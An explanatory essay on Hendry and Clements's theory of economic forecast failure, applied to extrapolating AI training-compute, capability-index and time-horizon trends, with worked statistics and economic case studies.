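# Hendry's forecast-failure argument and the extrapolation of AI compute and benchmark trends

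## What is extrapolated in AI forecasting, and what is a structural break?

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a straight line to its past values over time and extending that line into the future. AI forecasters use it often because several of the quantities they care about have grown at fairly steady rates for years. The economists David Hendry and Michael Clements argued that these forecasts fail mainly because the average level or growth rate of a series shifts after the forecast is made, and that a badly chosen model matters much less. Such a shift is one kind of structural break.

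### Growth on a logarithmic scale

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year grows exponentially. If it starts at A and grows by a factor g each year, its value after t years is

y = A × gᵗ

On an ordinary chart this curve hugs the floor for years and then shoots up, and it is hard to see by eye whether growth has sped up or slowed down. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

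log₁₀ y = log₁₀ A + t × log₁₀ g

Now the equation describes a straight line with slope log₁₀ g. A chart with a logarithmic vertical axis has the same effect because the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth looks straight on such a chart, and a bend means the growth rate has changed.

Forecasters quote the slope of a trend as a yearly growth factor, as orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten) gained per year, or as a doubling time, and each can be converted into the others. A quantity that grows 5× a year gains log₁₀ 5, or about 0.70, OOM a year. A doubling is 0.301 OOM, so it takes 0.301/0.70 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Conversely, a quantity that doubles every eight months grows by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8×, in a year. Doubling times can make large differences look small. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every 5.2 months grows about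 3,000-fold, while one that doubles every eight months grows about 180-fold.

### The series that forecasters extend

Some of the series measure what goes into a model, mainly training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts both the initial training run and later fine-tuning. When developers do not publish the figure, researchers estimate it, for example from the chips used and how long they ran. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, roughly 10,000-fold in all. For the wider set of "notable" models since 2010, Our World in Data gives 4.3× a year, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra highest at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, and many of the gaps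 are among the newest leading models, so the series is worst documented at its recent end, where any forecast has to start.

There is less evidence on training data. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), a news report on Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, gives a doubling time of about eight months for language-model datasets.

Other series measure what comes out. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, makes a poor long-run series, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly and the score stops moving. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They suppose that model m has a capability C, that benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that the score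 follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and two units above, 88%. The computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once, 1,324 of them from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Models with scores on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one tie the two together.

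The data don't determine this scale's zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues had to choose them. The published index uses a different choice, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

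Forecasters fit a line to the index itself, not to its logarithm, and in practice the index already behaves like a logarithm. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute and also tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, the other widely used measure of ability (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI model's time horizon in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then runs the model on every task six times and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon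 is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work unattended.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with 228 tasks, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Such wide margins are normal, and METR (2026) describes errors of about a factor of two in each direction. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software tasks. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

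The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, propagated the uncertainty about human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. However, horizon growth also depends on how difficulty rises with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series of models crossing the easy range could therefore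 show a burst of horizon growth with no change in the underlying pace of progress.

Forecasters use both the index and the time horizon as frontier series, which include only models that set a new record on release. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI in January 2025, but OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7 a month earlier, so R1 is excluded. Forecasters apply this filter because a forecast of when AI will be able to do something concerns the best model available, and a flood of small, cheap models would shift the average without changing what the best model can do. This leaves a short series. Epoch AI's list holds hundreds of scores, but only thirteen reasoning models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026.

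| Series | Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, notable models, since 2010 | 4.3× | 0.63 | 5.7 months | Our World in Data |
| Training data, language models | 2.8× | 0.45 | 8 months | Space War |
| Time horizon, since 2019 | 3.6× | 0.56 | 196 days | METR |
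| Time horizon, since 2023 | 6.9× | 0.84 | 131 days | METR |
| Time horizon, since 2024 | 17× | 1.2 | 89 days | METR |
| ECI, reasoning models, since September 2024 | 14 points | n/a | n/a | Epoch AI |

The three time-horizon rows describe overlapping data from different starting dates, and the choice of start changes the annual growth factor almost fivefold.

### Fitting the line and extending it

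The usual way to fit a trend line is least squares. Each record has a date tᵢ and a value yᵢ, which is a logarithm for compute and time horizons and a plain score for the ECI. The forecaster picks the intercept a and the slope b that make the sum of squared misses, Σ(yᵢ − a − b·tᵢ)², as small as possible. The answer for the slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

with t̄ and ȳ the averages. Dates far from the middle get the most weight, so the oldest and newest models largely decide the slope.

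For example, the thirteen reasoning-model records in Epoch AI's list run from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. A least-squares line through them rises 14.2 points a year, consistent with the published rate, and the records lie about 1.2 points from the line on average. Extending the line from June 2026 to early November gives a forecast of 168.

A forecaster would normally put a prediction interval around that number, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. The textbook formula for a forecast at date T is

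forecast ± k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (T − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here s is the typical miss, n is the number of points, and k is a multiplier, about 2.2 for thirteen points and 95% probability. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of the new model around the line, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term, which grows with distance from the data, for uncertainty about its slope. The formula gives a range of 165 to 171 for November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is above that range, but one high score is not enough to tell whether the slope has changed.

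The formula also gives a range for June 2029, three years after the last record: 204 plus or minus 6. Six points is about five months of progress at the current rate, which is a startlingly small margin for a three-year forecast. The margin is small because every term under the root measures doubt about one fixed line. The formula allows for not knowing the slope exactly. It makes no allowance for a slope that changes. If growth fell back in mid-2026 to the 6 points a year of the non-reasoning models, the index would be about 25 points below the forecast by June 2029, four times the stated margin. (It also treats the misses as independent of one another, which is doubtful for a series that can never go down.)

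Ho and colleagues made their own forecast by extending the frontier's past trend to October 2028. On their original scale, the frontier had risen 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They called the forecast naive because a slowdown in compute growth would bend the trend downward, and AI systems that speed up AI research would bend it upward.

### Breaks in level and breaks in slope

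A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series, so that a model fitted before the change no longer describes what follows. Suppose an index starts at 100 in year 0 and gains 10 points a year, reaching 140 in year 4. In year 4, the forecast origin, a forecaster fits a line to the data so far. The table shows the forecast and three ways the outcome might differ from it.

| Year | Forecast | Jump in level | Change in slope | One-year outlier |
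|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 5 | 150 | 158 | 155 | 158 |
| 6 | 160 | 168 | 170 | 160 |
| 7 | 170 | 178 | 185 | 170 |
| 8 | 180 | 188 | 200 | 180 |

After a jump in level, the forecast is off by 8 points every year. After a change in slope, the error starts at 5 points and grows by 5 points each year. The outlier is not a structural break, because the old trend line is right again a year later. In year 5, nobody could tell the outlier from the jump, and the change in slope had produced the smallest error of the three.

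The cases are easier to distinguish in the yearly gains. If the level jumps, the gain is 18 points for one year and then returns to 10. If the slope changes, the average gain rises from 10 to 15 and stays there. Hendry calls this shift in the mean of the growth rate a location shift.

The two kinds of break have very different effects on when the index reaches a given threshold. On the old line, it reaches 300 in year 20. The jump in level brings that forward to year 19.2, and would bring every other threshold forward by the same 0.8 years. The change in slope brings it forward to year 14.7, and would bring more distant thresholds forward by more years.

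Real forecasts of when a capability will arrive are also calculated by dividing the remaining distance by the slope. In February 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A horizon of 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, is 3.8 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, a model reaches 167 hours in early 2028; if it doubles every 89 days, a model gets there in January 2027. Experienced forecasters have already misjudged the slope. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled that in January the long-run trend had implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Within weeks the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about half that, and she judged her forecast much too conservative, even though the interval around the estimate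 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

If Hendry and Clements's explanation of failed economic forecasts also applies to trends in AI compute and benchmarks, a close fit to past data is little reason to trust a predicted arrival date. Forecasters would then need wider margins of error and methods that recover quickly after a structural break. But the explanation covers only what happens to a forecast if a break comes. We can learn how often breaks come, how large they are, and whether they have tended to speed up or slow down progress only from the record of AI compute and benchmarks.

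## Why did Hendry say that economic forecasts fail?

David Hendry, an econometrician at Oxford, and Michael Clements, then at Warwick, tried to explain the poor record of economic forecasts. British forecasters had failed to foresee the mix of high inflation and stagnation in the 1970s or the surge in consumer spending a decade later, and they underestimated the depth of the early-1990s recession. Naive rules, such as assuming that next quarter's growth will equal this quarter's, often beat large econometric models. In his 1993 presidential address to the Royal Economic Society, *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Hendry, 2008), Hendry listed what a successful forecast needs. The economy must have regularities that carry over into the future, and the forecasting method must capture them without also picking up irregularities that swamp the regularities.

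Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, use the term forecast failure only for forecasts that are significantly less accurate than the model's past fit, or its earlier forecasting record, led one to expect. Share prices are volatile, so any forecast of them misses by a lot, but this isn't forecast failure, because the same model missed by just as much in the past. The definition narrows the possible causes considerably. A fault that was already there when the forecaster fitted the model also affected the past misses, so it can't explain why the new ones are so much larger.

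### The theory they replaced

Forecasters had inherited a theory that assumes the model represents the economy well and the economy's structure stays much the same over the forecast period. If both assumptions hold, the forecaster should pick the model that best fits the past and expect about the same accuracy in the future. A theorem supports this by showing that the conditional expectation, meaning the average outcome given everything known when the forecast is made, is right on average, and that no other unbiased forecast has a smaller mean squared error.

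The theorem holds only if the future follows the same probability law as the past. Trygve Haavelmo, one of the founders of econometrics, stated that assumption in 1944, as Hendry (2005) recounts in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*. Economists knew it could be false. Hendry repeats Alec Cairncross's example of someone in 1940 forecasting Britain's national output for 1941. A German invasion would have completely changed the outcome, and data from the 1930s could not have helped the forecaster.

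Clements and Hendry assumed instead that models are simplified and wrong in many ways, and that economies evolve and sometimes shift abruptly. Few people would dispute either assumption, but together they remove most of the old guarantees. Under them, nobody can prove that a well-specified model will forecast better than a badly specified one, or that variables that cause the outcome will forecast it better than variables that don't. The two economists then asked which of a model's many flaws cause forecasts to fail.

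### What a shifted mean does

Suppose the variable to forecast, y, depends on N other variables observed one period earlier:

yₜ = θ₀ + Σ βᵢ(zᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − κᵢ) + εₜ

Here κᵢ is the average value of zᵢ, βᵢ is the size of its effect on y, and ε is a random error that averages zero. Each bracket also averages zero, so θ₀ is the average value of y. If y is economic growth and one of the z's is the interest rate, the forecast equals average growth when every z is at its average, and an above-average interest rate moves the forecast away from θ₀.

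Now let the forecaster leave out some of the variables. The forecast error becomes

error = Σ βᵢ(zᵢ − κᵢ) + ε, summed over the omitted variables

Each bracketed term averages zero, so the forecast is still right on average. This holds even if the omitted variables are correlated with the included ones, because the included coefficients absorb part of their effect and the remainder averages zero. The errors are larger than the complete model's, but the same variables were missing when the forecaster fitted the equation, so the past errors were just as large and there is no forecast failure.

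Next, suppose the effects change after the forecast origin, each βᵢ becoming βᵢ*. The error is Σ (βᵢ* − βᵢ)(zᵢ − κᵢ) + ε, which still averages zero but varies more. The averages κᵢ can also change without biasing the forecast, as long as θ₀ stays the same and the forecaster measures each variable in the model from its new average. A forecaster who keeps the old averages makes an average error of −Σ βᵢ(κᵢ* − κᵢ). Hendry (2000) warned of a similar problem in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*. If a forecaster wrongly includes a variable whose mean then shifts, the forecast moves even though the outcome doesn't.

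Finally, leave every β and κ alone and let θ₀ shift to θ₀*. The error is

error = (θ₀* − θ₀) + ε

and it averages θ₀* − θ₀. The forecaster here had the exact equation, with nothing missing and every coefficient correct, and the forecasts are still biased. They stay biased by the same amount in every later period until the forecaster changes the estimate of θ₀. If average growth drops from 2.5% to 1%, every forecast is 1.5 points too high on average. Re-estimating the equation on all the data helps only slowly. With 40 quarters from before the shift and 4 from after it, the estimated average has moved just one eleventh of the way.

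Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, tried this out on artificial data. They generated 50 observations from

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + γzₜ + εₜ

with ρ = 0.8 and γ = 1, and forecast the last ten, one period at a time. For the first five of those periods they halved ρ to 0.4, a large change in how strongly x depends on its own past, and then they restored it. The long-run mean of x is (μ + γκ)/(1 − ρ), where κ is the mean of z, so halving ρ moves the mean in some set-ups and leaves it alone in others.

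| μ | Mean of z | ρ | Long-run mean of x | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | Hardly affected, even with z omitted |
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 50 → 17 | Badly biased |
| 0 | 10 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 50 → 17 | Badly biased, with future z known |
| 10 → 50 | 10 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 100 → 100 | No failure, with z omitted |

The third and fourth rows are surprising. In the third, the forecaster had a correctly specified model and knew the future values of z, but the forecasts went badly wrong. In the fourth, the model lacked a relevant variable and both μ and ρ changed drastically, but the forecasts were fine because the effects of the two changes on the mean cancelled out. Hendry and Mizon also showed that many different combinations of changes in μ, γ and ρ produce almost the same path for x, so someone who sees only the data may not be able to tell what changed until long afterwards.

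### Why the errors persist

In the second row the forecaster sees each new value of x before making the next forecast. One might expect the forecasts to catch up within a period or two. They don't, and the reason is clearer if the equation (without z and the random error) is written in terms of the mean θ:

xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = −(1 − ρ)(xₜ₋₁ − θ)

With ρ = 0.8, x closes a fifth of its gap to θ in every period, which economists call equilibrium correction. This is sensible while θ is constant, because x does tend to return to its usual level. But the fitted model has θ fixed at 50, so when the true mean drops to 17, the model treats each low value as a temporary departure and forecasts a partial recovery toward 50.

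The following figures apply Hendry and Mizon's numbers to the average path, ignoring the random errors.

| Period after the break | Outcome | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | −20.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | −12.0 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | −8.8 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | −7.5 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 24.0 | −7.0 |

Every forecast after the first is higher than the latest observed value, while x keeps falling. The errors shrink at first, then stay near −6.7 until the mean shifts again or someone changes the model.

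Clements and Hendry point out that economists used to call such models "error-correction" models, although after a shift they do nearly the opposite of correcting errors. This very large class includes ordinary regressions, vector autoregressions (systems in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables), most models that central banks use, and standard models of financial volatility.

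Clements and Hendry's example from real data is British money demand in the 1980s. The model related M1, a measure of money that includes cash and current accounts, to income, inflation and an interest rate, and it had held steady for almost a decade. In 1984 a change in the law let banks pay interest on current accounts, which gave people reason to hold far more money in them. They estimated the model on data up to mid-1985 and forecast the next 16 quarters one at a time. It predicted repeated falls in real M1 during the fastest rise on record, and nearly all the outcomes fell outside the 95% prediction intervals. The bias went away when they applied the same estimated coefficients to the changes in the variables, which removes the fixed mean from the equation.

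### A full account of forecast errors

The examples so far may not be representative, so Hendry and his co-authors built what they call a taxonomy of all the possible parts of the forecast error. Hendry and Mizon's version, for a forecast one period ahead from a model that omits z, is the easiest to follow. In the table, an asterisk marks a value after the break, θₑ and ρₑ are the average values of the forecaster's estimates, and x_T is the latest observation.

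| Source of error | Term | Average error | Adds scatter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean shifts after the forecast origin | (1 − ρ*)(θ* − θ) | Not zero | No |
| The dependence on the past changes | (ρ* − ρ)(x_T − θ) | Zero | Yes |
| The model has the wrong mean for past data | (1 − ρ)(θ − θₑ) | Not zero | No |
| The model has the wrong ρ for past data | (ρ − ρₑ)(x_T − θ) | Zero | Yes |
| The latest observation is mismeasured | −ρ(x̂_T − x_T) | Zero only if the measurement is unbiased | Yes |
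| Estimates come from a limited sample | Two small terms | About zero | A little, less as the sample grows |
| The model omits z | γ*(z − κ*) | Zero | Yes |
| Random error | ε | Zero | Yes |

Three problems can bias the forecast. A wrong mean for the past usually comes from an earlier shift that the forecaster did not allow for, and careful testing of the fitted model should detect that shift. Mismeasured data matter at the time, but not once statisticians have revised the figures and the forecast is judged against the corrected data. The most likely cause of systematic failure is therefore a shift in the mean after the forecast origin.

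The zeros in the second and fourth rows are exact only for the first forecast after the break, when x is still centred on its old mean. In the worked example, x had fallen to 30 by the second forecast, so the change in ρ added 8 to an error of −20, giving the −12 in the table. The bias therefore changes over time but doesn't disappear.

Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, describe a more general version of the taxonomy that doesn't depend on any particular equation. It is an accounting decomposition, so it applies to any forecast error, whatever the economy does. A forecaster can use it to identify which sources can cause a run of errors in the same direction.

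### Bad luck and changed odds

A single huge error might also be bad luck. Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, separate three reasons why an outcome can be hard to predict, and an Oxford Martin School page illustrates them with dice. Three sixes in a row should come up once in 216 tries. Anyone can work out those odds, but nobody knows when it will happen, and Hendry and Mizon call this intrinsic unpredictability. Ten sixes in a row have odds of about one in 60 million, but would probably still happen if a billion people played every day. This illustrates instance unpredictability, which concerns rare, extreme events, often called black swans, whose timing and size nobody can know in advance. In the third case, a cheat switches on a hidden magnet for his own throws and switches it off for yours. The magnet changes the odds, so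 your calculations no longer apply. Hendry and Mizon call this extrinsic unpredictability, and a location shift is its most damaging form.

Forecasters can usually tell a black swan from a shift by the outcomes that follow. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of a value ten or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100. If draws are independent, the chance of two in a row is at most 1 in 10,000. After a black swan, the next outcome will therefore most likely be ordinary and could fall on either side of the forecast. After a shift, outcomes keep landing near the new mean, so the old forecast keeps missing in the same direction.

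Whether a series shifts can depend on whether one measures its level or its rate of change. Average age at death has risen over the centuries from about 40 to about 80, but the yearly gain in rich countries has been steady since about 1860, apart from the First World War and the influenza epidemic that followed. For income per person, the growth rate itself shifted, from a fraction of 1% a year before the Industrial Revolution to around 2% in rich countries now.

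Hendry and Mizon prove that a forecaster who lacks some of the relevant information will make larger errors but still be right on average, provided that the probabilities stay the same. If the probabilities change and the forecaster misses it, even the conditional expectation, which the old theory treated as the best possible forecast, is centred on the wrong value. After the shift, an analyst can explain it, or at least add a marker for it to the model, which is why economists find it much easier to account for the last crisis than to forecast the next.

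### How often do economic relationships change?

The standard evidence comes from Stock and Watson's *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1994, journal version 1996). Stock and Watson took 76 monthly US series for 1959 to 1993, including output, jobs, prices, interest rates and money, and turned most of them into growth rates or changes. They predicted each series from its own last six values, and again with the last six values of one other series added, which made 5,700 pairs.

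Stock and Watson tested whether the coefficients of these equations stayed constant. A sup-F test, which searches for one break at an unknown date, rejected constancy at the 5% level for half of the 76 single series, where chance alone would give about 5%. At the 10% level, it rejected constancy for about 60% of the pairs, and another test did so for more than 70%. Prices and interest rates were especially unstable. The sup-F test found breaks clustered around 1974–75 and 1980–81 and at the ends of the period searched.

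Hendry and Mizon cite this study as evidence that location shifts occur from time to time, but it is weaker support than the citation suggests. Stock and Watson also ran tests that can detect shifts in the intercept, and these seldom rejected stability. They concluded that intercept shifts were not a major feature of the data. The tests may have missed some real shifts, because a mean that drops for a year and then recovers is easy to miss in 420 months of data, but the result is not positive evidence for them. The study does show that relationships between economic variables often change.

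In the second half of the paper, Stock and Watson fitted sixteen models to the data up to the end of 1978 and used them to forecast the following 15 years, one month ahead. Some of the models let their coefficients drift over time, which should help if the coefficients really change, but it rarely did. Equations with constant coefficients, either fixed in 1978 or re-estimated every month on all the data so far, gave the best forecasts in 57% of the pairs, compared with only 10% for the two-variable models with drifting coefficients.

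We would expect this from Hendry's argument if most of the changes left the means alone, because such changes do little harm and there is little to gain from following them. It would also happen if the changes were too irregular for those models to follow, and the study can't separate the two explanations. British output provides more direct evidence of shifts in the mean. Hendry estimates that breaks occurred in annual UK GDP in roughly 15% of years since 1880.

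### Britain's recession of 2008

In February 2007 the Bank of England expected steady growth until the end of 2009. A year later it expected a slowdown. Output then fell at an annual rate of 9%, after 16 years of uninterrupted growth.

Hendry and Mizon used the episode as a test. They fitted a simple equation to British GDP growth from 1989 to 2007, and then forecast each of the 14 quarters from the start of 2008 to mid-2011 from the quarter before. The equation fitted the past well:

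growth = 0.537 × last quarter's growth + 0.012

apart from one adjustment for 1990. Its long-run mean is 0.012/(1 − 0.537), or growth of about 2.6% a year, and the equation closes nearly half of any gap to that figure in each quarter. While output was collapsing it therefore kept forecasting a recovery. Hendry and Mizon compared it with a robust device, a version of the same equation that starts from the latest growth rate and has no fixed mean to return to. The device's typical error on the data used for fitting was much larger, 0.021 against 0.013. Over the first five quarters of the forecast period, though, its root-mean-square error was 0.062 against 0.122 for the original equation.

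Hendry and his co-authors later compared more kinds of model over the same 14 quarters, using data going back to 1958. Some of the models included inflation and interest rates. The models with the best past fit failed during the recession, but they did not fail significantly once the economists differenced them or added the latest error to the next forecast. For quarterly growth, one set of estimated coefficients gave some of the worst forecasts when used in the ordinary way and some of the best when used in differences. All these forecasts were for one quarter ahead and used figures published in July 2011, which forecasters did not have in 2008.

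The same economists then forecast unemployment through the same recession, using annual data from 1865 to 2008 to make six forecasts for 2009 to 2014. This time the ordinary models did well, and those that allowed for past breaks did best. Adjusting the forecasts did not help, and in 2010 it made them worse. GDP fell by about 6% in 2008–2009, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. In 1991–1992, a 2% fall in output had raised it from 7% to 10%.

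Their explanation is co-breaking, in which two series break together and the relationship between them survives. Over 150 years, British unemployment had tended to rise when the real interest rate was above the economy's growth rate and to fall when it was below. In the recession growth collapsed, but the Bank of England cut its rate to 0.5% and bought huge amounts of bonds to bring down long-term rates. The gap between the real interest rate and growth therefore moved much less than either of them. A model fitted to a short sample and using growth alone predicted a large rise in unemployment that did not happen.

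This comparison fits the theory, because the ordinary models failed where the mean shifted and were hard to beat where it didn't. The economists also looked at unemployment in 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, when its mean shifted, and the robust forecasts did better. But the comparison covers only two variables in one country, with 14 forecasts for one and six for the other. The co-breaking explanation also came after the event. Someone forecasting unemployment in 2008 could not have known that the Bank's response would roughly cancel the collapse in growth.

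### Qualifications from within econometrics

Large changes in an economy can go unnoticed if they leave the means of its variables unchanged. In 1,000 simulations of a two-variable model economy over 120 periods, Hendry reversed the sign of almost every coefficient halfway through but kept both means at zero. A standard test found the break in fewer than a quarter of the runs, even though it used the critical values for a break whose date is known. Clements and Hendry also changed all the intercepts and feedback coefficients of a two-variable system by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of its random errors. They kept the means unchanged, and the resulting chart looked almost the same as the original. When they shifted only the means, by three standard deviations, the break was obvious.

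The changes that are hard to detect do little damage to forecasts, but they can mislead anyone who uses the model to choose a policy. In Hendry's simulation, a model fitted across the break gave misleading estimates of how one variable responds to another, sometimes with the wrong sign, and the error barely showed in its forecasts. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model describes cause and effect correctly. A model can also forecast badly after a shift in the mean and still be right about the effect of a change in interest rates.

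Whether a series has a break depends partly on the model, so a bad model can also contribute to forecast failure. The M1 equation failed because it left out the interest rate on current accounts, and a model that included that rate need not have failed after 1984. A perfect model, one that matched the economy before and after the change, would never fail. But adding the missing variable often just moves the problem to forecasting that variable. In Hendry's example, a model of inflation without oil prices would have failed in the oil crisis of the 1970s, and so would a model with oil prices, unless the forecaster had foreseen the crisis.

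No method in this literature removes the first error after an unforeseen shift. Clements and Hendry say that they offer understanding more than solutions, and that a forecaster can avoid the run of errors that follows the first. The length of the forecast therefore matters. They cite a comparison by the Norwegian economists Øyvind Eitrheim, Tore Anders Husebø and Ragnar Nymoen between the Norwegian central bank's model and simple rules that adapt quickly. Over a single stretch of 12 quarters, the bank's model did best and the most adaptive rule did worst. When the economists split the same stretch into three and restarted every method for each part, the most adaptive rule did best.

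Shifts are hard to detect even just after they happen. The newest figures are the least reliable, so a sudden jump may be a measurement error that statisticians will later correct. Adjusting the forecast is right if the shift is real but makes the forecast worse if the jump is an error, and the forecaster has to choose before knowing which it is.

The most important exception for trends is a model whose own mean or trend is wrong. Clements and Hendry rank this as the next most important cause of forecast failure after a shift during the forecast period. Leaving out a variable that averages zero does little harm, but a trend does not average zero. If a series trends upwards and the model has no trend, its errors soon become large. If the model has a trend with the wrong slope, the gap between forecast and outcome widens every year, even when nothing in the underlying process has changed.

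## Does the argument apply to a straight line on a log chart?

It does, and with fewer exceptions than Clements and Hendry found in economics. They showed that most changes in a model's coefficients leave its forecasts right on average, because each coefficient multiplies a variable that averages zero once the forecaster measures it from its own mean. A trend line has the same form:

y = ȳ + b(t − t̄)

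Over the past data, t − t̄ averages zero, but every future date is later than t̄, and the distance grows each year. A change in b therefore makes later forecasts miss in the same direction.

The slope is also the mean of the yearly gain. If u is the distance of each observation from the line, then

yₜ₊₁ − yₜ = b + (uₜ₊₁ − uₜ)

and the bracket averages zero. A change in b is therefore a location shift in growth.

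Now suppose that after the forecast origin T the series follows a new line, a* + b*t. The forecast error h years later is, on average,

error = J + (b* − b) × h

where J = (a* − a) + (b* − b)T is the jump in level at the forecast origin. A jump in the opposite direction can cancel a change in slope, but only at one date. About the only harmless change left is in the scatter around the line, which can grow or shrink without biasing the forecast.

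Hendry shows that when a variable fluctuates around a constant mean, the forecast bias levels off at the size of the shift in that mean. If the variable has a trend, only the bias in the growth forecast levels off. The error in the forecast of the level grows every year, so on a log chart the forecast is off by a growing factor. If the growth of training compute fell from 5× to 2.5× a year, a forecast at the old rate would be double the actual value after one year and 32 times the actual value after five.

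### An 18-point gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI fits one trend line to the record-setting non-reasoning models and another to the record-setting reasoning models, so we can put real numbers into the formula. The table extends the non-reasoning line to 9 June 2026, the date of the last record in the data.

| Line | 12 September 2024 | 9 June 2026 | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
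| Non-reasoning models | 132.6 | 143.7 | 6.4 |
| Reasoning models | 137.3 | 162.0 | 14.2 |
| Gap | 4.7 | 18.2 | 7.8 |

The gap of about 18 points consists of the 4.7-point jump and the change in slope, which added 7.8 points a year over the 1.74 years between the two dates. The change in slope accounts for three quarters of the gap. The old line would not have reached 162 until the spring of 2029, almost three years late. The jump on its own was unremarkable, because the new line started just below 137.7, the top of the old line's 90% prediction interval when the first reasoning models appeared.

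Nobody made this forecast. Five of the ten records behind the non-reasoning line came out after the first reasoning models, so a forecaster in early September 2024 had only the other five. A least-squares line through today's scores for those five rises 2.3 points a year and reaches 133 in June 2026, 29 points short. If 6.4 is the better estimate of the old slope, the extra 11 points come from a badly estimated trend and would have appeared even without a break. Someone who sees only the 29-point miss can't tell how much of it came from the break and how much from the badly estimated trend.

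### Using compute instead of the calendar

A forecaster might hope to avoid the problem by relating capability to its causes. Ho and colleagues use the equation

capability = a + b × ln(compute)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a stands for the quality of the algorithms, which rises over time. They estimated b by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama family. Their average converts to about 4 ECI points per unit of ln(compute), or 9 points for a tenfold increase. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes a value of about 6.5 from Epoch AI's work, which makes a tenfold increase worth 15 points.

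Compute itself has a trend, so the same difficulty returns. Let g be the yearly growth of ln(compute) before the break and g* the growth after it. If a stays fixed after the forecast origin, the error is

error = J + [(b* − b) × g* + b × (g* − g)] × h

The error still grows with the horizon, but now the slope can shift for two reasons: extra compute may raise capability by more or less than before, or compute may grow at a different rate. With b at 6.5, a fall in compute growth from 5× to 2.5× a year slows the index's growth by 4.5 points a year. Knowing future compute removes this part of the error but leaves the part due to b. A change in the pace of algorithmic progress adds a further error, which can't be predicted from compute data.

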